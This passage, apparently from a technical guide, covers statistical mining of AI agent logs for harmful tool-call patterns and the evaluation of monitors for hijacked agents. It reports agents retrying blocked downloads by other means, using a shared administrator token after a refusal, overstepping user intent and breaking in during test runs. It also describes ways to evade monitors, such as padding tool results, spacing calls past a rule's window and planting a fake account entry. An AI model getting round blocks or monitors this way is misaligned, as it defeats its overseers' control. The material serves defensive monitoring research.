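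Long sessions cause a similar problem because they contain many tools. If the 1,000 rare tools occurred only in the 5,000 longest sessions, about 2,500 pairs would occur together by chance instead of 125. Hämäläinen and Webb describe swap randomisation as one remedy. A program shuffles the log many times but keeps the number of tools in each session and the number of sessions for each tool the same. The analyst then checks how often a shuffled log contains the pattern at least as many times as the real log does.

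These adjustments remove some innocent explanations, but they can't show that a pattern is harmful. For that, the analyst needs labels.

### Fisher's exact test

Once somebody has labelled the six thefts, the analyst can test whether a pattern occurs in them more often than expected by chance. Fisher's exact test is a common choice. Suppose a pattern occurs in two sessions of the invented log, both thefts.

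| | With the pattern | Without it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thefts | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Other sessions | 0 | 99,994 | 99,994 |
| Total | 2 | 99,998 | 100,000 |

The test keeps the totals fixed and assumes that the pattern has nothing to do with theft. If the log has N sessions, n of them thefts, and the pattern occurs in s sessions, the probability that exactly x of those s sessions are thefts is:

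P(x) = C(n, x) × C(N − n, s − x) ÷ C(N, s)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed number of thefts and every higher number.

In this example, the first session with the pattern has a 6 in 100,000 chance of being a theft. If it is, the second has a 5 in 99,999 chance. Multiplying these gives a p-value of about 3 in a billion. If the pattern had occurred only once, in a theft, the p-value would be 6 in 100,000.

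### Correcting for millions of tests

A p-value of 0.00006 is less convincing when it comes from a large search, because such a search produces many p-values that low. If each of the six theft sessions has ten calls, each contains up to 210 ordered patterns of four calls, for a total of up to 1,260. Any pattern that appears in just one theft session will pass a 5% test if it occurs in fewer than about 850 sessions overall. Nearly all of the 1,260 patterns could therefore pass, including those made up of routine file reads and searches.

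The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false discovery at 5% or less by dividing 5% by the number of tests. With 50 kinds of call, there are 6.25 million possible four-call patterns, so the p-value cutoff for each test falls to 8 in a billion.

| Sessions with the pattern | Thefts among them | p-value | Passes? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00006 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 3 in a billion | Yes |
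| 3 | 2 | 9 in a billion | No |
| 8 | 6 | below 1 in a billion billion | Yes |

A pattern that occurs only in two thefts passes the test, but it would fail if even one harmless session contained the same calls.

A looser method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns that pass. The analyst sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no higher than its rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests. That pattern and all those before it in the list pass. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2012), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, say that researchers often prefer this method for association rules because mining is exploratory and a later study can check the results. An operator can check the patterns by reading the sessions.

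Even with this method, a pattern that occurred once would not be significant. For a p-value of 0.00006 to pass, at least 7,500 of the 6.25 million patterns would need p-values that low, but the six thefts contain at most 1,260 patterns.

### The smallest p-value a pattern can reach

A pattern that occurs in one session can't have a p-value below 0.00006, even if that session is a theft. Every pattern has such a minimum, which it reaches when as many of its sessions as possible are thefts. For a pattern that occurs in s sessions, where s is no larger than the number of thefts, Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues (2014), in *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, give this formula:

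Smallest attainable p-value = C(n, s) ÷ C(N, s)

The lowest p-value a pattern can reach depends on how often the pattern occurs, but not on which of its sessions are thefts. Before testing any patterns, the analyst can therefore identify those that could never be significant. The statistician Tarone realised that these patterns can't become false discoveries either, so the correction for multiple testing doesn't have to count them.

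| Sessions with the pattern | Smallest p-value with six thefts | Most tests it could survive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.00006 | 833 |
| 2 | 3 in a billion | about 17 million |
| 3 | 0.12 in a trillion | about 417 billion |

In 2013, Terada and colleagues used this idea in LAMP, a method they applied to combinations of proteins that control genes. LAMP starts with a high minimum support and lowers it one session at a time. At each step it counts the patterns that meet the minimum, and it stops before the count exceeds the limit in the last column.

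In a random log with ten calls per session and 50 equally common tools, about 5 million four-call patterns would occur in two or more sessions. That is below the maximum of 17 million for a minimum support of two, so this minimum is acceptable. A minimum of one would include almost 6 million patterns, far above its maximum of 833. LAMP would therefore set the minimum support at two and divide 5% by 5 million instead of 6.25 million. This raises the p-value limit from 8 to about 10 in a billion, just enough for the pattern with two thefts and one harmless session to pass.

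The gain can be much larger in a real log, where many combinations never occur. If only 400,000 four-call patterns occurred in two or more sessions, the limit would be 125 in a billion. A pattern found in two thefts could then pass even if it also occurred in seven harmless sessions.

LAMP also removes the need to guess a minimum support, but only when there are labels. Sugiyama and colleagues made the search roughly 100 times as fast in tests on graph data by starting at the lowest possible support and moving to the next level as soon as the program found too many patterns. With the invented labels, the program would stop searching at a minimum support of one when it found the 834th pattern, then move on to two.

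The number of labelled thefts limits what any such test can find. If the company had labelled only one theft, no pattern could have a p-value below 0.00001, so none could remain significant after correction for more than 5,000 tests. Discarding harmless sessions also weakens the test. With a balanced sample of six thefts and six harmless sessions, the smallest possible p-value would be 1 in 924, and a pattern could remain significant after correction for at most 46 tests. Keeping all 99,994 other sessions is better because they show how rare the pattern is in normal work.

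### Shuffled labels and holdout testing

Bonferroni's correction can be too strict because many patterns overlap. If a pattern of five calls occurs in two thefts, so do the shorter patterns inside it, and they are hardly separate discoveries. Permutation testing accounts for this overlap. The analyst assigns the six "theft" labels to random sessions, records the lowest p-value of any pattern, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The 50th-lowest of these 1,000 values becomes the significance limit, because only 5% of the random labellings produced a p-value that low.

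Liu, Zhang and Wong compared permutation testing with direct corrections, such as Bonferroni's, and with holdout testing. Permutation testing detected real rules best but required a lot of computation. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) uses the smallest attainable p-value to reduce this computation.

Webb's holdout method reduces the number of tests instead. Hämäläinen and Webb describe three steps:

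1. Divide the data into an exploratory set and a holdout set.
2. Search the exploratory set in any way and choose a limited number of patterns.
3. Test only those patterns on the holdout set, with a correction for their number.

Suppose the analyst holds out a random half of the invented log, which contains three of the thefts, and chooses 100 patterns from the other half to test. The Bonferroni limit is 0.0005. A pattern that occurs in the holdout half only once, during a theft, has a p-value of 3 in 50,000, or 0.00006, so it passes, although the same p-value failed among 6.25 million tests.

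Holdout testing leaves fewer examples in each half of the log. A pattern that occurs in only two thefts has about a 50% chance of falling entirely in one half. The analyst would then either never choose it or find no sign of it in the holdout set. LAMP uses the whole log, so it suits patterns this rare better. But holdout testing works well for a pattern that occurs in all six thefts, because the chance of all six landing in one half is only 3%. It also helps when the analyst has tried so many definitions of items, gaps and sessions that nobody can count the tests.

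### Significance is not a measure of harm

The coarse chain of query, compression and email has a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so its link with theft is very unlikely to be chance. But only 6 of the 90 sessions containing the chain are thefts, so an alert on it would still be wrong 93% of the time.

The same is true of a single common call. External emails occur in 10% of all sessions and in all six thefts, which gives a p-value of about one in a million. But only 0.06% of sessions with an external email are thefts. Collecting more data would make the p-value smaller without raising this share. Liu, Zhang and Wong therefore recommend combining statistical significance with measures of practical importance chosen by experts in the field.

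Significant patterns can also contain irrelevant items. In an example from Hämäläinen and Webb, being male is associated with prostate cancer, but having a "G" in one's name has nothing to do with either. The combination of all three is still more common than it would be if being male were unrelated to the other two. Similarly, if agents happened to read a file in every theft, a search could return the detailed theft pattern again with "file read" added. Webb argues in *Discovering significant rules* that in many applications a rule is interesting only if all of its items contribute to the association. One way to enforce this is to split the pattern into two parts in every possible way and require a significant association between the parts each time.

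A more basic problem arises when the labels come from searching for the pattern being tested. Suppose the analyst found the six thefts by searching for full-table queries and emails to never-seen domains. A test would then show a strong link between that pattern and theft, but only because the analyst had looked for thefts nowhere else. The evidence would be much better if the analyst had learned of the thefts another way, such as from customers' complaints.

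### Repeated runs count as one case

Fisher's test treats every session as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if several sessions have the same cause. In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 test runs involved break-ins, but four of the six were attempts at the same test. Suppose those four runs shared a pattern that occurred nowhere else. By our calculation, Fisher's test would give a p-value below one in a billion billion. But if the runs came from 1,000 different tests and we counted each test once, the pattern would have occurred in one of the three tests with a break-in and in none of the other 997. The p-value would then be 0.003, which would not remain significant after correcting for a search of even 20 patterns.

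Misuse by one person has the same effect. If one employee carried out all six invented thefts, counting by person would leave one thief among 2,000 people, and the p-value could not fall below 0.0005. The malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied are a real example. One publisher made more than half of the 157 skills, but Fisher's test treats them all as independent.

The analyst can reduce this problem by counting each person or scenario once, or by shuffling labels between people instead of between sessions. In holdout testing, the analyst should put all of a person's sessions in the same half. Otherwise, one thief's habits could appear in both halves and look like a confirmed pattern.

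### A study of 347 agent traces

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) shows how much these corrections can matter. Deng analysed 347 tasks that real agents in one system, DunCrew, carried out over eight days, and labelled each step as explore, execute, plan or verify. Tasks averaged 8.7 steps, and 92.5% succeeded.

Deng singled out one warning sign, a pattern in which the agent planned, explored and then planned again. Only 83.3% of the 42 tasks with this pattern succeeded, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.05. We can reconstruct the counts from the paper's totals.

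| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan, explore, plan | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Other tasks | 19 | 286 | 305 |
| Total | 26 | 321 | 347 |

Tasks with the pattern failed 16.7% of the time, compared with 6.2% for other tasks. We calculated a p-value of 0.026 using Fisher's test, so the difference is significant if this is the only pattern we test.

The pattern is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Four kinds of step allow 64 three-step patterns, which lowers the Bonferroni limit to 0.0008. Even two tests would lower it to 0.025, just below the p-value, and the paper reports success rates for five three-step patterns. If none of the 64 patterns were related to failure, up to three could still be expected to have p-values below 0.05. With the same totals, ten of the 42 tasks, rather than seven, would have had to fail for the pattern to be significant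 after correction.

The pattern may still be harmful. Deng estimates that a reliable analysis of three-step patterns needs about 1,500 traces, over four times as many as the study had. There is much stronger evidence that tasks with a larger share of planning steps were more likely to fail (p < 0.0001). This result would remain significant after correction for all 64 patterns and the six features in the same analysis. The three-step pattern may simply be one sign of this broader link, since two of its three steps are planning.

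But planning might not cause the failures. Agents also plan after something has gone wrong, so a difficult task could produce both more planning and more failures. Deng also introduced a program partway through the study that warned agents about certain habits, including late planning. The success rate was 88.1% in the 101 tasks before this change and 94.3% in the 246 after it. If the pattern was more common in the earlier period, that could explain part of its link to failure. Testing the two periods separately and combining the results would help check this.

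Deng also examined 2,000 public traces from SWE-agent, a coding agent that resolved 16.9% of its tasks. SWE-agent must issue a command at every step, so its traces contain no planning steps. The plan, explore, plan pattern could not occur in these traces, so they neither support nor contradict it.

Deng reports that two other findings did replicate: agents often fail to check their work, and they get stuck exploring. Both were clearly linked to failure in the SWE-agent traces.

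| SWE-agent traces | Resolved (338) | Unresolved (1,662) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a check follows an edit | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Chance that more exploration follows exploration | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Longest run of exploration, on average | 4.8 steps | 11.0 steps |
| Total steps, on average | 16.0 | 30.1 |

The evidence for these connections comes mostly from the second dataset. In the first, all 20 tasks in which a check directly followed an execution step succeeded, but 20 tasks chosen at random would all succeed about 20% of the time. Tasks with three exploration steps in a row succeeded 94.4% of the time in that dataset, slightly above average. Repeated exploration appeared in both systems but was linked with failure only in SWE-agent. Some of the difference in the longest runs must also come from trace length, since unresolved tasks had almost twice as many steps in which a long run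 could occur.

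## Turning patterns into alerts and measuring them

A mined pattern becomes an alert when a program checks new sessions for it and sends the matches to a person. The program needs only the pattern, not the miner, so it can check every session. Zavrak's detector scores a session after its last call, which suits an audit but can't stop a theft. A check before each call could hold the email in the hypothetical theft until somebody approves it. Cursor supports such checks because it can wait for an outside program's answer before running a command. Elastic set its program to approve everything and only log it, because it expected developers to abandon an agent that slowed them down.

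A weekly count of recurring misuse, such as using the shared administrator token after a refusal, would be as useful as 1,500 separate alerts. But each theft needs its own alert, so it matters how many of those alerts would be correct.

### Precision when harm is rare

Precision, the share of alerts that come from harmful sessions, depends on three rates. Prevalence is the share of sessions that are harmful. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert.

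Precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

In the invented log, 0.006% of sessions are thefts. An alert on the coarse chain of query, compression and email catches all six thefts and 84 of the 99,994 harmless sessions, a false positive rate of 0.084%. Six of the 90 alerts are therefore true, a precision of 6.7%. If 2% of sessions were thefts, the same rule with the same error rates would have a precision of 96%.

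For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the prevalence. With six thefts in 100,000 sessions, the operator can tolerate about six false alerts. Harm this rare is realistic, since the break-ins in Anthropic's July review were even rarer.

The detailed pattern, a full-table query and an email to a domain not seen before, raises 8 alerts, of which 6 are true. Its 75% precision looks much better, but the analyst chose the pattern by looking at the same six thefts used to measure it. With only eight alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from about 41% to 93% even if the analyst had chosen the pattern in advance.

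Suppose the next 100,000 sessions contain six thefts. In three, the agent uses the old method. In two, it copies the customer table in small portions before compressing and emailing it. In one, it uploads the data instead of emailing it. If the harmless sessions stay the same, the two rules perform as follows.

| Rule on the next invented log | Alerts | True alerts | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
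| Query, then compress, then email | 89 | 5 | 6% | 83% |
| Full-table query and never-seen domain | 5 | 3 | 60% | 50% |

The detailed rule still has respectable precision, but it misses half of the thefts. An operator who read only the alerts wouldn't find out, because the missed thefts are in sessions that raise none.

### Trained detectors at a 2% attack rate

Researchers seldom test detectors on attacks this rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations, including Zavrak's. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source.

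Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic sessions of agents handling email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In the attacked sessions, instructions hidden in a tool's result hijack the agent. They trained the detectors on labelled sessions, so the results don't test mined rules, but the formula for precision is the same for both.

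One detector is a logistic regression that weights ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the results, along with how often the agent called each tool. The other is a neural network that takes the same ten features and the ordered sequence of tool names as input. The researchers set each detector's alert threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and left it unchanged for the test.

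| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |

The logistic regression ranks an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time (its AUROC), but it raises 12 false alerts for each true one when 2% of sessions are attacked. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it doesn't measure the ratio of false alerts to true ones.

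If its rates held at the invented log's prevalence of 0.006%, the sequence model would catch about four of the six thefts and flag about 4,500 harmless sessions, or about 1,100 false alerts for each true one. An analyst who reads 90 sessions a day would need 50 working days to read the harmless ones.

A third detector, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 harmless test sessions. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would mean about 400 false alerts in the invented log. By our calculation, an operator would need to see no false alerts in about 50,000 harmless sessions to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.006%.

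The false-alert rate also depends on the kind of harmless session. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A company whose staff often export customer data can therefore expect more false alerts than one whose staff rarely do, even with the same detector and the same number of thefts.

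### Unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

To imitate a company that adds new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors during the test. They also included a logistic regression that used only the ten features and no tool names.

| AUROC | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Logistic regression with tool names | 0.879 | 0.787 |
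| Logistic regression without tool names | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The rankings reversed completely, and the switch happened when about half of the calls used familiar tools. The sequence model's false positive rate also rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. It treated every new tool as the same "unknown" symbol, which had never occurred in its training data. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with this symbol during training, the false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

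A mined rule would probably fail in the opposite way. If the invented company switched to a new email program, a rule containing the old program's name would stop matching and produce no more alerts. The operator might then think the misuse had stopped.

The detectors also failed to transfer to a second benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. Their AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same types of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks there can be recognised.

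This is partly because the detectors can learn how researchers made a benchmark instead of how a hijacked agent behaves. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have shorter tool results. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker-controlled text cut the sequence model's detection rate from 68.2% to zero, although the researchers did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

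A company that mines its own log avoids some of these problems because the rules come from its own tools and staff. For the same reason, it shouldn't expect its rules to work at another company.

### Rules that people write

An analyst can write a rule for a harmful chain that has never occurred in the log, so written rules need no support. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes five such rules for agents that use MCP. One would block the call and raise a critical alert if an agent read sensitive data and tried to send it over the network within the next five calls. The paper assumes that attackers don't know the five-call limit. An attacker who knew it could evade the rule by making extra calls between the read and the send.

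ChainWatch is a design, not a working system. Narayan and colleagues found no suitable labelled sessions to test it on, so they traced five attacks from earlier research through it on paper, including the theft from private GitHub repositories. Its detection rate and false positive rate have therefore not been measured.

A test of a similar pattern suggests that false alerts could be a serious problem. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines attacks in which somebody plants an address in an agent's memory and the agent later sends data to it. When the agent could get the address only through a logged memory call, all 289 successful attacks included a retrieval before the send, but so did between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions in tests of 13 models. At a prevalence of 1%, the precision would be at most 3.85%.

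Checking the recipient did not solve this. A rule against outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside recipients, and the rule combined with the retrieval pattern still flagged 45%. Leong recommended the retrieval pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew that advice.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules on recorded runs. Each rule requires approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of harmful chains of ordinary-looking tool calls, and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo. They also flagged 36 of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs (29.3%). AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action they recognised.

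More specific rules did better. For banking tasks, the researchers compared a rule that flagged any unapproved payment with one that flagged only unapproved payments to people who had not appeared in earlier account data. The narrower rule flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44%, and its detection rate was 70%, down from 79.2%. The percentages for harmless runs are rough because they are based on only 25 runs.

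An attacker can also make a new recipient look familiar. In Kekatos and colleagues' tests, planting one line that resembled an account entry stopped the rule from flagging 94% of the banking runs it had previously caught. The researchers fixed this by accepting only names returned by a lookup the agent had made. The "never-seen domain" in the invented log has a similar weakness, because a thief could first get the agent to send a harmless email to the domain.

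### Ordinary work that looks like an attack

Security companies have used written rules for years, but coding agents are changing what those rules catch. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a week of alerts in June 2026 from Windows computers running agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Counted by machine, rules about access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity and rules about running programs for 28.8%.

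In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website using certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried several variations and then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows program, which the software also blocked. Switching methods after a block used to be a sign of a human attacker, but Sophos now sees ordinary agents do it routinely.

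The token misuse in the invented log follows the same pattern. A rule for "refusal, then a different method" would catch it, but would also flag many agents that are only trying to install software. The rule needs to include the token to distinguish the misuse from those installs.

It isn't always clear what counts as a false alert. In one case, a rule blocked a browser tool that Claude Code was using because the tool decrypted stored browser data. Sophos considers the action almost certainly harmless in context but thinks the rule was right to block it, because the action is risky whoever takes it. An operator therefore needs to decide whether a "true" alert means that somebody intended harm or that the agent did something the company doesn't allow.

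Sophos calls its data a first pass. The percentages are each rule's share of the alerts. We can't use them to calculate a false positive rate because they don't tell us how many harmless sessions raised an alert.

### Profiles of normal behaviour

Another approach is to learn what agents normally do and flag anything else. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) starts from sessions known to be normal. It works out which tools usually follow which, splits the sessions into short standard sequences, and has a language model summarise the conditions for each one. For example, a medical agent should refer a patient to an orthopaedic specialist after recording knee pain, but not after recording a cough. A new session raises an alert if its calls come in a new order or break one of these conditions.

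The researchers built a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. The best result for the clinic agent was a precision of 96.7% and a detection rate of 96.3%. From the reported figures, we calculate that half of the test sessions were abnormal and that the false positive rate was about 3.3%. If 2% of sessions were abnormal, precision would fall to about 37%.

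In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had deliberately altered. Such methods suit agents with a fixed workflow, like the one tested, which had five stages in a set order. A coding agent's order of work varies much more, so more of its harmless sessions would probably look new.

A profile can flag a harmful chain the first time it happens, but it may fail to flag misuse that is already common. If the invented company built a profile from its existing log, the 1,500 sessions with a refusal and then the shared token would count as normal. In TraceAegis, new sessions can add to the learned order of calls but can't remove anything from it. The company should therefore mine the log for recurring misuse before using it to build a profile.

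### A language model that reads each session

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta. A language model uses it to check, from the user's request and the agent's calls, whether the latest call serves a goal that the user did not set. Unlike the trained detectors, AlignmentCheck worked on AgentDojo without training on its data, with an AUROC of 0.93. It can't run on a log like Elastic's, which leaves out the user's requests.

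With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in AgentDojo but 31.3% of those in AgentDrift. The table applies the published rates to a prevalence of 2% and to the invented log. We calculated the last two columns ourselves, except for the precision figures from Abbasi and colleagues.

| Method and test data | Study | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% | False alerts per true one at 0.006% |
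|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five written rules, AgentDojo | Kekatos and colleagues | 70.1% | 29.3% | 5% | 7,000 |
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | Liu and colleagues | 96.3% | 3.3% | 37% | 570 |
| Sequence model, AgentDrift | Abbasi and colleagues | 68.2% | 4.5% | 24% | 1,100 |
| AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | Abbasi and colleagues | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% | 720 |
| AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | Abbasi and colleagues | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5% | 6,000 |

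The data differ too much to rank these methods, but none would be practical on its own at the invented log's prevalence.

Some language model checks have much lower error rates per call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check that runs before risky actions. In a test on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The slower second stage reconsidered only the blocked calls and reduced that figure to 0.4%. However, the second stage also lets through more harmful calls. The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

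A miner could provide the first stage, and a language model could then read the sessions it selects. In the invented log, the coarse chain reduces 100,000 sessions to 90. About 5 true and 3 false alerts would remain with AlignmentCheck's AgentDojo rates, or about 5 true and 26 false with its AgentDrift rates. The second estimate may be closer, because the 84 harmless sessions all resemble a theft. In either case, a person could read all the alerts, but the combination would miss any theft that did not follow the coarse chain.

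### Dividing the log for a test

A holdout test of alerts should split the log by time instead of at random, because rules mined from old sessions have to work on new ones. If the invented log covers 20 weeks, the analyst could mine the first 15 and test the rules on the last five.

Some tasks will occur in both periods, so the analyst should report the results for new tasks separately. Zavrak's metadata detector did much worse on unseen tasks, but Abbasi and colleagues found little loss on AgentDrift, where new tasks in a domain use the same tools as old ones. The analyst should therefore hold out tools as well. For example, the company could leave one of its email programs out of the mining data and check whether a rule about "external email" still catches thefts that use it. The analyst should also report the share of test calls that use tools found in the mining data.

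The last five weeks would contain about 25,000 sessions, enough to estimate how often a rule raises false alerts. But they would contain only 1.5 of the six thefts on average, with an 18% chance of containing none, so the company needs a way to measure missed thefts that doesn't rely on the real log.

### Counting false alerts

The test should measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of harmless session, such as customer lookups, approved exports and maintenance. Suppose all 84 false alerts on the coarse chain came from 600 approved exports. The rate would then be 14% for exports and zero for everything else. If exports tripled at the end of the financial year, the false alerts would probably triple too, which the overall rate of 0.084% would not show.

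Testing a detector on ordinary text is a poor substitute for testing it on tool calls. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined programs that look for planted instructions. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. Those alerts would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because one flagged result is enough to stop a task.

For the same reason, the operator should count alerts per 1,000 sessions instead of per call. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor designed to flag 5% of calls flagged at least one call in 59% of sessions. The share would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they tended to fall in the same sessions. Even Anthropic's error rate of 0.4% per call would affect about 18% of sessions with 50 checked calls if the errors were independent.

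The coarse chain raises 0.9 alerts per 1,000 invented sessions and the detailed pattern raises 0.08. A company can compare these rates with the time its staff have to review alerts. Too many alerts may also make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Reviewing alerts is a different job from approving commands, but the people doing it could tire in the same way.

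### Planting known chains

The company can measure what a rule misses by planting harmful chains and counting how many raise an alert. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve its check, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

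The invented company could plant 60 thefts of fake customer records, with 20 using the original method, 20 copying the table in small portions and 20 uploading the data. The detailed rule might catch all of the first group and none of the others. The results for each group would be more useful than the average detection rate of 33%, which depends on how many thefts of each kind the company planted. Even if the rule caught all 20 thefts in a group, its true detection rate could be as low as 86%.

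Whoever plants the thefts should keep some variants secret from the analyst who writes the rules. The company should also exclude the planted sessions when it calculates precision, because sixty extra thefts would raise the prevalence elevenfold and make the alerts look far more reliable than they are.

A rule can also flag the right session for the wrong reason. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of 847 pattern rules on coding sessions in which an agent began to do something harmful at a known step. The rules caught 86% of these sessions, but more than three quarters of the alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. The company should therefore check which call in each planted session raised the alert.

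### Mining again when the tools change

New tools and software updates can break a rule without a visible error. Elastic found that new versions of coding agents come out quickly and that the content of the log entries changes with them. If an update renamed the field that holds an email's recipient, the detailed rule in the invented log would stop matching.

The company should mine the log again when it adds, renames or removes a tool, and at regular intervals in between. It can keep the old rules running until the new ones have passed the same tests. After each update, it should also rerun a few of the planted thefts. If these no longer raise alerts, the analyst should check the log format and the tool names before concluding that real thefts have stopped.
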